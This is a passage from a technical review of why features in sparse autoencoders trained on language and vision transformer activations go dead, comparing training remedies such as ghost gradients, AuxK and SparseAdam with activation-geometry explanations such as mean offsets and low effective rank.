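In their results, a standard TopK SAE with 1,536 features and k = 16 had only 23 live features after layer 9, while one trained with the new term had 161. Both explained more than 99% of the variance, so the standard SAE left hardly any residual for a revived feature to explain. If it uses all 16 of its active features on each scan, its average live feature fires on 70% of scans, which makes its description of the data dense as well as small. The extra features still seem worth having, because the activations in the larger set were more consistent between two groups of patients (a correlation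 of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the standard SAE).

### Ghost gradients

Resampling acts in sudden jumps. Jermyn and Templeton wanted a steady gradient for dead features, so they proposed ghost gradients, an extra loss computed at every training step from the dead features alone. They treat a feature as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens. The SAE first runs as usual and leaves a residual r = x − x̂. The dead features then make their own attempt at reconstructing r, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU:

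g = Σ exp(pᵢ)dᵢ, summed over dead features

ĝ = g · ‖r‖ / (2‖g‖)

L_ghost = s‖r − ĝ‖²

Here pᵢ is the feature's pre-activation. The factor s scales the ghost loss to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss. The method treats s and the factor that rescales g as constants when computing gradients, so training cannot reduce the loss by adjusting them.

The exponential is positive and increasing even where the pre-activation is negative, so a feature that the ReLU would set to zero still gets a gradient. The rescaling makes the dead features' output half as long as the residual. If that output points roughly in the residual's direction, making it longer reduces the loss, and the SAE can do that only by raising the pre-activations. The pre-activations rise until some of the features fire under the ordinary ReLU.

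Jermyn and Templeton report very few dead features with ghost gradients, often none. The SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. Ghost gradients roughly double the compute, but leaving half the features dead also doubles the compute per live feature. The method therefore uses less compute per live feature than resampling when resampling leaves more than about half the dictionary dead.

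Anthropic later found a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients, but fixing it made the training loss worse. It reported that the method brought a big improvement on one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and said it did not understand well why or when the method helps. In the March 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, the team wrote that after other changes, including bug fixes, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from several earlier interventions. A note on the original ghost-gradient post refers readers to that issue for the team's changed view.

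Results from vision are no more encouraging, since ghost gradients did not prevent early-layer CLS features from dying in the CLIP SAEs of Joseph and colleagues.

### AuxK

AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, follows the same idea at a much lower cost. On each token it selects the k_aux currently dead features with the largest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

ê = Dz_aux

L_total = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

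Here z_aux holds the activations of the selected dead features and is zero everywhere else. The weight α is usually 1/32, and k_aux is a power of two close to half the number of dimensions (512 for GPT-2 small). Gao and colleagues found that training is not very sensitive to either value. The encoder has already computed the pre-activations, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute.

With AuxK and a better encoder initialization, 7% of the features were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations. They had not been able to train it to convergence. They say AuxK generally removes almost all dead features by the end of training. It also seems to have removed the almost-dead ones. Their plot of how often features fire did not show the "ultralow density cluster", the separate group of very rare features that Bricken and colleagues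 had found. This suggests that the cluster came from the training method and was not a property of language models.

Wang and colleagues confirm that AuxK reduces the number of dead features. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the attention outputs of a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With k = 50, an average of 16,144 features were dead without AuxK and 55 with it. AuxK also improved reconstruction slightly.

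However, they also found that not every live feature is useful. They compared AuxK with an initialisation that points features along the directions in which the activations vary most. At the largest dictionary sizes, up to a million features, AuxK had fewer dead features but a higher reconstruction error. They conclude that the features it revives contribute little. This is a problem for comparing two transformers by their dead counts. AuxK can bring both counts close to zero, which would hide a regulariser's effect even if most of the features in one SAE were revived ones that do almost nothing.

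### Better starting points

Keeping features alive from the start took less work than reviving them. To do this, Gao and colleagues and Anthropic independently initialized the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so each feature starts out responding to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The two matrices can then diverge during training.

A short calculation shows why this helps. If a feature adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction when the residual is r, the squared error changes by

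zᵢ² − 2zᵢ(dᵢ·r)

If the encoder and decoder directions are random and unrelated, dᵢ·r is as likely to be negative as positive when the feature fires, so the right-hand term averages out and the error rises by zᵢ². Training then lowers the activation, possibly until the feature is dead. If the directions are instead the same and have length one, and nothing else has been reconstructed yet, then zᵢ equals dᵢ·r, and the error falls by (dᵢ·r)² on every token where the feature fires. The benefit is smaller in a real SAE because thousands of features fire together and interfere with one another, but each feature at least tends to reduce the error at the start of training.

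In an experiment on GPT-2 small with 2 million features and k = 32, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in dead features to the combination of AuxK and this initialisation. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe combines the transposed initialisation with the gradual increase in λ, a learning rate that decays to zero over the last 20% of training, and a penalty that accounts for the length of each decoder column. Anthropic reports less than 1% dead features without AuxK, resampling or ghost gradients. The team had not tested every change separately, so the result can't be attributed to any single one. Gao and colleagues offer some support for the gradual increase in λ, because they used it instead of resampling for their comparison SAEs on GPT-4 and again had few dead features.

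In *Circuits Updates* (2025), the Anthropic team also chose the encoder biases from data. It ran a sample of activations through the untrained SAE and gave each feature the bias that made it fire on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of features. About 10,000 features therefore fired on each input at the start. The sparsity penalty rose from zero throughout training, gradually reducing that number. Because the biases depended on the features' actual pre-activations, even a feature whose pre-activation would otherwise be negative on every input started alive.

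This recipe needs some adaptation for vision. In a dictionary of 49,152 features, the size Joseph and colleagues used, each feature would initially fire on 20% of tokens. With 16,384 features the rate would be 61%, and with the 2,048 features of the DINOv2 SAEs, the formula gives nearly 500%, which is impossible.

The same recipe includes a small penalty on features that don't fire, which pushes them back towards their thresholds. The penalty's weight is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because it applies whenever a feature is silent, and most features are silent on most inputs. Anthropic calls the penalty extremely helpful in reducing dead features and believes the choice of biases is important too, but it gives no counts of dead features and had not extensively tested the individual choices. It asks readers to treat its updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

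### SparseAdam

The optimiser itself may kill features. SAE researchers usually train with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

The Adam optimizer keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of g². It then moves the weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient is constant and nonzero, m = g and v = g², so each step has size η.

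When a feature has been silent for a long time, both averages, m and v, have decayed almost to zero. When it next fires, m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes about 0.032|g|, so each weight moves by about 3.2η. The weights keep moving after the feature falls silent again, because m shrinks by only 10% per step while v hardly changes. In total, one batch in which the feature fires moves each weight by about 32η, which may be far enough that the feature never fires again.

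Wang and colleagues call this problem stale momentum. They say that momentum accumulates while a feature is inactive, which isn't quite right, since m decays when the gradient is zero. But the formulas do lead to the disproportionately large updates they warn about. Their solution is SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a feature's averages and weights only when the feature is active. As a result, v doesn't shrink during a long inactive period, and the weights don't change.

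Wang and colleagues reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features by combining SparseAdam with their initialisation. Part of that drop came from the initialisation, which reduced the number of dead features on its own but still left many at that size.

### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung apply the idea behind the transposed start throughout training. They compute an alignment score for each feature, the inner product of its encoder row eᵢ and its decoder column dᵢ. In ordinary SAEs the scores form two groups, with many features near 1, which are well aligned, and a substantial fraction near 0. They regard the features with scores near 0 as uninterpretable artefacts of training.

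Their method, published in May 2026, forces every score to be exactly 1. It trains a free vector vᵢ for each feature and computes the encoder row from it:

eᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢdᵢ, with αᵢ = (1 − vᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

For example, if dᵢ is (1, 0) and vᵢ is (0.2, 0.5), then αᵢ is 0.8 and eᵢ is (1, 0.5), whose inner product with dᵢ is 1. An input of 3dᵢ then gives a pre-activation of 3, before any bias, which is the amount needed to reconstruct it. The encoder can still respond to other directions, but it must also respond to dᵢ, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The method has no settings to tune and no auxiliary loss.

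Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned SAEs on two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In SAEs with about 4,000 features, about 20% of the features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs and almost none were dead in aligned ones. The improvement also appeared in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, and reconstruction was generally better at the same L0. They did not test any vision models.

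They say that the method prevents features from dying, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this. A feature with an alignment score of 1 can still have a bias so negative that its pre-activation is below zero on every token, and it would then get no gradient, as in any other SAE. The method seems to make death less likely by making features useful earlier. Language models are also an easy test, since Anthropic had already got below 1% dead features on them by other means. A vision transformer on which AuxK fails would be a harder test.

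### The models that tuning does not fix

This view has held up well for language models, where researchers have greatly reduced the number of dead features in mostly dead dictionaries by changing the initialisation, the penalty schedule or the optimiser. It also explains part of the variation in dead features across vision transformers, because researchers have used very different values of λ, k and dictionary size. If the view also holds for regularised transformers, the difference in dead features between them and unregularised ones should disappear when researchers tune the SAE separately for each transformer. This is easy to check, but comparing the transformers at one fixed setting isn't enough, because that setting may suit one of them better.

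Simon and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing models rather than regularisers. They trained TopK SAEs with the same architecture, dictionary size and k on models of language, images, proteins and genomes, and tried the same range of learning rates on each. For every language model, they could train an SAE with no dead features. For many of the vision and protein models, even the best run left most features dead, and adding AuxK still left at least 75% dead in the worst cases. One configuration, which included auxiliary losses, left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model.

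The same k and dictionary size worked for every language model in the comparison. This is evidence against one possible defence of the training view, that k and the dictionary size also need tuning for each model, although the results on Llama show how much k can matter. If dead features are simply stuck, we still need to explain why optimisation leaves most features stuck on one model's activations and almost none on another's.

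## The view that activation geometry decides which features die

Simon and colleagues conclude that "feature death in SAEs is often not a training problem at all." On the worst models, most features were dead before the first gradient step, though the researchers had expected unusual activations to distort the loss and slowly break the SAE during training. They trace this to the mean of the activations. When the mean is large relative to the spread, the SAE's random starting weights largely determine which features can ever fire.

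In a plain-language summary of their work, Simon and colleagues write that 50 to 95% of features go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

Before training, an SAE typically has biases of zero and encoder rows that point in random directions. Let wᵢ be the starting encoder row of feature i, scaled to length one, and let μ be the mean activation vector over all tokens. The feature's pre-activation on a token x is then

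wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The term wᵢ·μ is the shift, which is the same for every token, and wᵢ·(x − μ) is the signal, which depends on what the token represents.

Suppose one of 768 dimensions has a value of 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the constant dimension gets a shift of 10. The signal from the other dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 1, so the feature fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the shift is −10 and the feature never fires. Both weights are small for a random direction, where the typical size is 0.036. Only about 9% of features have a weight close enough to zero for the image to affect whether they fire.

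Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by outlier severity:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. In the example, γ is about 36. The direction of μ does not affect γ, so ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each give the same γ as one with a mean of 1,000.

Simon and colleagues call a feature dead by ReLU if a negative shift keeps its pre-activation below zero on every token. They call it dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but features with larger shifts always fill the k places.

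### From γ to a death rate

The derivation relies on the fact that, in d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shifts therefore vary across features with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, and a feature's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Their ratio is γ. The √d cancels, so γ is comparable between models of different width.

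A feature with a negative shift survives the ReLU if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one token. Among N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, which is C/γ standard deviations below the average shift of zero. The share of features that far down is

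P(dead by ReLU) ≈ Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE with n features, the feature has to beat a higher bar than zero. If γ is large, nearly the same k features win on every token, so the bar is roughly the k-th largest shift. That is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero, and replacing zero with this bar gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the values that Simon and colleagues use for most of their SAEs, t_k is about 2.42. The formulas then give the following:

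| γ | C/γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |

The TopK formula already counts the features that are dead by ReLU, because a feature that never exceeds zero never exceeds the TopK threshold either. The total share of dead features at γ = 5 is therefore 94%. As γ grows further, the ReLU share approaches 50%, since half of all random directions point away from the mean, and the total approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2%. In that limit L0 is still 64, but the same 64 features fire on every token, so differences in the SAE's output no longer come from which features are active.

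According to the formula, quadrupling the dictionary to 32,768 features with the same k yields only 43% more live features at γ = 5, for a total of about 690.

The TopK formula assumes a fixed bar, and it matches experiments closely only when γ is above about 3. Both formulas also assume that the signal is normally distributed. Some real activations have heavier tails, and their occasional very large signals activate features that the formulas predict are dead. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations. Several layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5 to 15% fewer features dead by ReLU than predicted, so the ReLU formula is closer to an upper bound.

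The derivation also treats tokens as independent, although patches from one image are not. This matters less here than it does for rare features. If 100,000 patches were equivalent to only 10,000 independent tokens, C would fall to 3.72, and the ReLU share at γ = 5 would rise from 20% to 23%.

### Measuring γ in real models

Simon and colleagues began with synthetic activations, in which they could set the offset of one dimension. The share of dead features rose steadily with γ and closely followed the predicted ReLU curve. Changing the spread while keeping the mean fixed gave the same curves, so their ratio matters, not either value alone.

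They then computed γ for 454 layers of 19 models and ran untrained SAEs on each layer. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the layers identically, was 0.82 between γ and death by ReLU and 0.89 between γ and death by TopK. These correlations are more impressive because the formulas have no parameters to fit. But neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer than 454 independent tests.

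Vision transformers account for 121 of the layers, taken from two sizes each of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a transformer-based image generator. The set does not include CLIP.

In these models, γ is easy to mismeasure because some tokens have much longer vectors than others. Doubling a token's vector doubles all its pre-activations at initialisation, so the same features still rank highest. But a few very long vectors inflate σ and lower the measured γ. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise every token before computing γ, although they train the SAEs on the original activations. On the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, normalising raised γ by a median factor of 5.3 and by as much as 16.9. When γ was computed without normalising, layers with higher γ had fewer dead features (a correlation of −0.61). Comparing two vision transformers by raw γ could therefore rank them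 in the wrong order.

The next table gives the share of dead features in untrained SAEs with k = 64 and 8,192 features. For each model, it shows the layer where centring leaves the most dead features. It includes GPT-2 and the genomic model Evo1 for comparison.

| Model | Layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Dead, raw | Dead, centred | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 1 | 5.43 | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
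| DINOv2-L | 1 | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B | 1 | 2.85 | 86.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evo1 | 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the offset alone accounted for DINOv3-B's 86.4%, γ would be about 3 under the TopK formula. That is far below AlphaFold3's value of about 15, but it is enough to exclude most of the dictionary because only 64 of 8,192 features can be active on any token.

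These DINOv3 numbers differ from those of Gu and colleagues, who found at most 55 dead features among 16,384, but the two results are compatible. Gu and colleagues counted after training, in the second-to-last layer, and used the large version of the model, which Simon and colleagues did not study. Death rates can also differ greatly between layers of the same model. In ESM3 they range from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Neither DINOv3 result includes γ for the layer that Gu and colleagues used.

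OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes an independent case in Bird-MAE, a vision transformer that takes spectrograms of birdsong as input. About 80% of the features in TopK SAEs trained on its activations were dead from the start. The developer compared these activations with those of a middle layer of the large DINOv3, which had caused no trouble, and found that a single dimension was responsible. That dimension's values ran from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. Even if the values were spread evenly over that range, their mean would be about six times their standard deviation.

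The offset appears after the network's first feed-forward block and stays there. It has little effect on later blocks because each begins with a LayerNorm, which normalises the vector and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, and the weight for this dimension is close to zero. OSU NLP Group solved the problem by training the SAE on the output of a LayerNorm. Normalising alone would probably not have been enough, since Simon and colleagues found that LayerNorm without learned weights did not remove outlier-induced death. This makes sense because normalising leaves the same dimension dominant within each token.

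### Why training is slow to remove the offset

Training could undo the damage by moving the bias b to μ, which would remove all the shifts. In the synthetic experiments, b reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 20, it had reached about 90% after 2 million steps. When γ was 30 or more, it had reached only 50 to 70%, and 75 to 90% of the features were still dead.

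The bias learns the mean slowly because the live features learn it first. Each weight is multiplied by its input, so a tiny change to the weight on an outlier dimension has a large effect on the pre-activation, while a change to the bias has the same effect however large the activations are. Once the live features reconstruct μ, the residual shrinks and so does the gradient that moves b. When Simon and colleagues froze all the features at γ = 20, b reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, but when the features trained too, it had reached only 87% after a million.

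The distance can be very large in real models. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest rate Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps move an entry of b by about 100. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000. If most of that length is in one dimension, b can cover about 0.1% of the distance, which is consistent with the measured value of less than 0.3%.

The starting dead count depends only on γ, but the final count depends on the absolute length of the mean. Layer 9 of ESM3 and AlphaFold3 both have a γ of about 15, and both start with about 98% of features dead. AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long, and after equal training it still had 98% of features dead, while ESM3 was down to 83%. A regulariser that only doubled all of a transformer's activations could therefore raise the final dead count of a TopK SAE without changing γ or the starting count.

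Features that are dead by TopK recover sooner, within about 200,000 steps at γ = 20, even when b is frozen. The features that TopK selects at the start fire on every token and build up large activations to reconstruct μ. When those activations later fall, other features get into the top k. But the fall also permanently pushes some live features below zero, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death. At γ = 20 there is about one collateral death for every two recoveries. At γ = 30 and above, collateral deaths and recoveries are about equal, so the dead count barely moves even though many features change status. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76.

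This explains AuxK's mixed results. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead features before using them to reconstruct the residual, so a feature that is negative on every token gets no gradient from it. AuxK doesn't speed up the learning of b either. It does give a gradient to features that are positive but outside the top k, which keeps them from dropping below zero. At γ between 10 and 20, many of the lasting deaths are collateral, so AuxK can save a large part of the dictionary. At 30 and above, most features that are dead by ReLU have been dead since initialisation, and AuxK no longer prevents the collateral deaths.

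Ghost gradients reach features with negative pre-activations, but at a pre-activation of −20 their exponential factor is about two billionths. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients fail against large offsets, but they have not confirmed it.

A large offset might also explain why over 90% of features died on CLIP's CLS token in early layers, despite ghost gradients. The token starts out identical for every image, so in early layers its mean is probably large relative to its spread. If so, γ should fall with depth as the number of live features rises, which could be tested by measuring γ on the CLS token at each layer. If Joseph and colleagues had already centred the activations, low effective rank would be the more likely geometric cause.

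### Mean-centring

Because training moves b toward μ too slowly, Simon and colleagues initialize b to μ. The pre-activation becomes wᵢ·(x − μ), which removes the shift. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every activation vector, and it adds no computation when the SAE runs.

On AlphaFold3, mean-centring reduced the share of dead features at initialisation from 98% to under 5%. The benefit lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training in an ordinary TopK SAE, about 25% in one with AuxK, and almost none in a centred one. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have low γ. In JumpReLU SAEs on the vision models, it reduced the dead share from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

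This is stronger evidence than the correlation with γ, because centring removes only the offset and leaves the transformer unchanged. But centring is also a choice about how to train the SAE, so this view and the training view differ less than the opening quotation suggests. Both sides would change the SAE, but they disagree about whether general methods of reviving features are enough or researchers first have to measure the activations.

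SAE researchers have centred activations before, but inconsistently. Simon and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues started b at the mean, that later Anthropic releases left this out, and that Gao and colleagues centred activations, commenting briefly that it helps training. If Gao and colleagues also centred activations for the SAEs that lost up to 90% of their features when no remedy was used, an offset can't have killed those features. The training view probably explains deaths like those better.

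The choice of centre needs particular care in vision transformers. For 15 of the 19 models, it makes no difference whether b starts at the mean or at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors. In the other four, including both DINOv3 models, a few tokens with extremely long vectors pull the mean away from the other vectors. In one dimension, for example, the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 have a mean of 20 and a median of 1. Subtracting the mean leaves four of the five numbers at −19, which creates a new offset.

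On layer 3 of DINOv3-B, starting b at the arithmetic mean raised the share of dead features at initialisation from 57.6% to 91.7%, while starting it at the geometric median reduced the share to zero. A researcher who subtracts the arithmetic mean from DINOv3's activations might therefore conclude that centring doesn't work. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default.

They also tested whether the additional live features are useful. On ESM3, they checked how many of 187 known biological concepts the features matched. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 features captured 73, and a centred one of the same size captured 127. Even a centred SAE with only 2,048 features captured 100.

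The DINOv3 experiment used a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's top-activating images are according to a separate CLIP model. Almost no features in the uncentred SAE had a meaningful score, while most of the centred SAE's dictionary scored above zero. A dead feature has no activating images and scores zero, so the comparison largely counts live features and is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. In ESM3, for example, centring raised the number of features with a non-zero score from about 1,500 to 5,000 but only doubled the number above 0.5. The centred SAE therefore has more coherent features, but they make up a smaller share of its live ones.

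Centring does not protect features from dying later. On centred activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a ReLU SAE with the strongest L1 penalty lost about 80% of its features, although it started with none dead from an offset. Very high learning rates had a similar effect on synthetic data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge they did not analyse death from sparsity pressure and that their account mainly concerns TopK SAEs on the residual stream.

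### Activations that vary in few directions

Centring also fails when the activations have very low effective rank. Suppose that, after centring, every activation vector is au, where u is a fixed direction and the number a varies by token. The pre-activation of feature i is then a(wᵢ·u). The k features with the largest wᵢ·u fire on tokens where a is positive, and the k with the most negative wᵢ·u fire where a is negative. No other feature fires, so with k = 64, only 128 of 8,192 features are alive, whatever the mean was.

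Evo1 comes close to this extreme, with 99% of its variance in 4 of 4,096 directions. Centring reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and training reduced it only to about 58%. All the features that remained dead were dead by TopK. Among the vision models, layer 1 of DINOv3-7B has an effective rank of about 5 out of 4,096, and nearly a quarter of its features start dead even after centring. The problem mostly affects the earliest layers, and the middle layer of DINOv3-7B that Simon and colleagues used for training did not have it.

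They suggest that centring alone is not enough when effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their results include exceptions, so this threshold is a warning sign rather than a sharp limit. After centring, DINOv2-L has only 2.3% of features dead at an effective rank of 1.30%, while layer 1 of ESM3 has 20.8% dead at a slightly higher 1.44%.

Wang and colleagues found a milder form of low rank in the attention outputs of language models, which are the updates that attention blocks add to the residual stream. These outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs. They trace the difference largely to the matrix that combines the attention heads' results, which compresses those results into fewer directions. The pattern is less universal than they claim, because in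 their measurements on Qwen3-4B the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122).

Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues.

To test the link with dead features, they trained TopK SAEs on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The results for 32,768 features were:

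| Activations | Effective rank | Dead, L0 of 32 | Dead, L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

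Attention outputs have more dead features than the residual stream in every layer and at both sparsity levels. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of features are dead in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23. Wang and colleagues started both SAE biases at zero and did not measure γ, so differences in the mean may have contributed. They say that the correlation is strong but the causal mechanism is unresolved, and that it could involve optimisation or competition between features.

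Their remedy, the initialisation that they compared with AuxK, is called Active Subspace Initialization (ASI). It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and find the d_init directions with the most variance.
2. Draw random decoder weights and project them onto those directions.
3. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train as usual.

Wang and colleagues used 768 of the 4,096 directions, though anything from 256 to 2,048 worked well. Projecting onto random directions instead made the SAEs worse. With k = 50 and 32,768 features on the layer 15 attention output, ASI left an average of 4 features dead, compared with 55 for AuxK, and gave the lowest reconstruction error. In the SAE with a million features, ASI brought the dead share below 1% only when combined with SparseAdam.

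On layer 7, as at the largest dictionary sizes, AuxK left fewer dead features than ASI (98 versus 5,308), but ASI gave better reconstruction. In a blind rating, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in coherence between features from SAEs with and without ASI. ASI seems to produce more live features of about the same quality.

The method brought little benefit on the residual stream, where researchers usually train vision SAEs, because the effective rank there was already high. It also failed when training began with many active features and gradually reduced their number, because the features drifted out of the active directions during the dense phase.

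ASI may also work partly by removing the offset. If μ lies mostly outside the selected directions, the projection removes most of each feature's alignment with μ. Comparing ASI with mean-centring on the same attention outputs would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the offset.

Simon and colleagues prefer principal component (PCA) whitening for the most extreme cases. It rotates the centred activations so that each axis is a principal direction, then rescales every axis to a variance of one, which gives random features an equal chance of activating. The dead share at initialisation fell to zero on every model they tested. On Evo1 they also equalised the variances gradually, and the dead share fell steadily to zero at about 60% of full whitening. This is direct evidence that uneven variance causes these deaths, at least at initialisation.

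ASI did not meaningfully help on Evo1 at Wang and colleagues' recommended settings. A single direction still dominates within the 768 selected directions. Only d_init values of 1 or 2 reduced the number of dead features, but these values start the whole dictionary on one line or in one plane.

One drawback of whitening, which ASI avoids, is that it changes what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation normally adds 1,000 times as much to the loss in the high-variance direction. After whitening, it adds the same amount in both, so the loss gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, whether they contain structure or noise. Explained variance also measures something different after whitening, so scores for whitened and unwhitened SAEs are not comparable.

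### What the geometry view predicts for a regularised transformer

Simon and colleagues did not test regularised models. Their account implies, though, that if a regulariser raises γ or lowers effective rank, an SAE without the matching preprocessing will have more dead features, even if the transformer holds as many concepts as before. The ESM3 experiment supports the claim that the number of dead features can change while the model's concepts stay the same, since centring recovered 54 additional biological concepts from the same activations. In Bird-MAE, most features were dead because of an offset that has little effect on the network's computation.

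A modest change in γ could greatly change the number of live features. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the TopK formula gives about 1,300 live features at γ = 3 and 480 at γ = 5. Training choices could plausibly shift γ by that much. Simon and colleagues cite research that traces a related kind of outlier to the optimiser and the architecture, and other work finding that outliers help stabilise training. They leave open why γ differs between models.

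Testing this prediction takes little compute, because most of these features are dead before SAE training begins. A researcher can run the same untrained SAE on at least 100,000 tokens from the regularised transformer and from its unregularised counterpart, count the dead features, then repeat the count with b at the geometric median and again after whitening. If the difference in dead features disappears with centring, the regulariser changed the offset. If it remains after centring but disappears with whitening, the regulariser concentrated the variance in fewer directions. If a difference appears only during SAE training, the SAE's learning rate, its sparsity penalty or the absolute length of the mean is a more likely cause.

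A change in effective rank is harder to interpret than a change in γ. The offset is the same for every token, so removing it loses no information about any particular image. A fall in effective rank could mean that a few directions have grown much stronger while the others still carry the same information, or that the transformer has stopped representing some things. Whitening would revive dead features in both cases, so researchers would also have to check whether the revived features respond to anything coherent.

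## The view that the counts show how a model stores concepts

Some researchers treat an SAE's results as a measurement of the underlying model. On this view, a model that packs fewer concepts into superposition leaves an SAE with less to disentangle. Gorton and Lewis (2025) give three reasons in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*: a model with more superposition has more concepts in total for the SAE to cover, more of those concepts are present in any one input, and when their directions overlap heavily, the SAE must either activate extra features alongside a strong one or leave out weak ones.

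If a regulariser reduces superposition, L0 should therefore fall in a ReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE, where k fixes L0, reconstruction should improve instead. Gorton and Lewis make no prediction about dead features, but their argument implies that more of the dictionary should go unused because there are fewer concepts to cover. Either change would then be a finding about the model. The claim that spatial smoothing reduces superposition relies on this reading of the counts.

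One of the predictions about L0 and dead features can hold while the other fails. L0 is the sum of the features' firing rates, so if a model loses 1,000 concepts that each appear on one token in 10,000, L0 falls by only 0.1, although 1,000 features may have nothing left to represent. Even those features need not die, because the SAE can use them for concepts it had missed if large models hold more concepts than any dictionary captures, as the training view assumes.

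### Why robustness should reduce superposition

Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, developers generate such examples while the network trains and include them in its loss.

Elhage and colleagues explained the link to superposition with their toy networks. These compress an input x, which has one entry per concept, into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and then reconstruct it:

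x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each row of WᵀW holds the weights used to reconstruct one concept. For the first concept, the row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it. The ε entries are the interference, which does little harm on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can change all the entries of x at once, choosing the direction of each change so that they all push the first output the same way.

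If we ignore the ReLU, a change of length λ in the input can shift the first output by at most λ times the length of the row. Without superposition, the row has length 1. With 100 concepts stored equally strongly in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.2, so the row's length is at least about 2.2 and the same input change can shift the output more than twice as far.

In their experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of concepts per dimension. They noted that robust models should therefore represent fewer concepts and perform worse. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's length, which are no longer small changes. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples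 in practice, because other good theories explain these examples without superposition.

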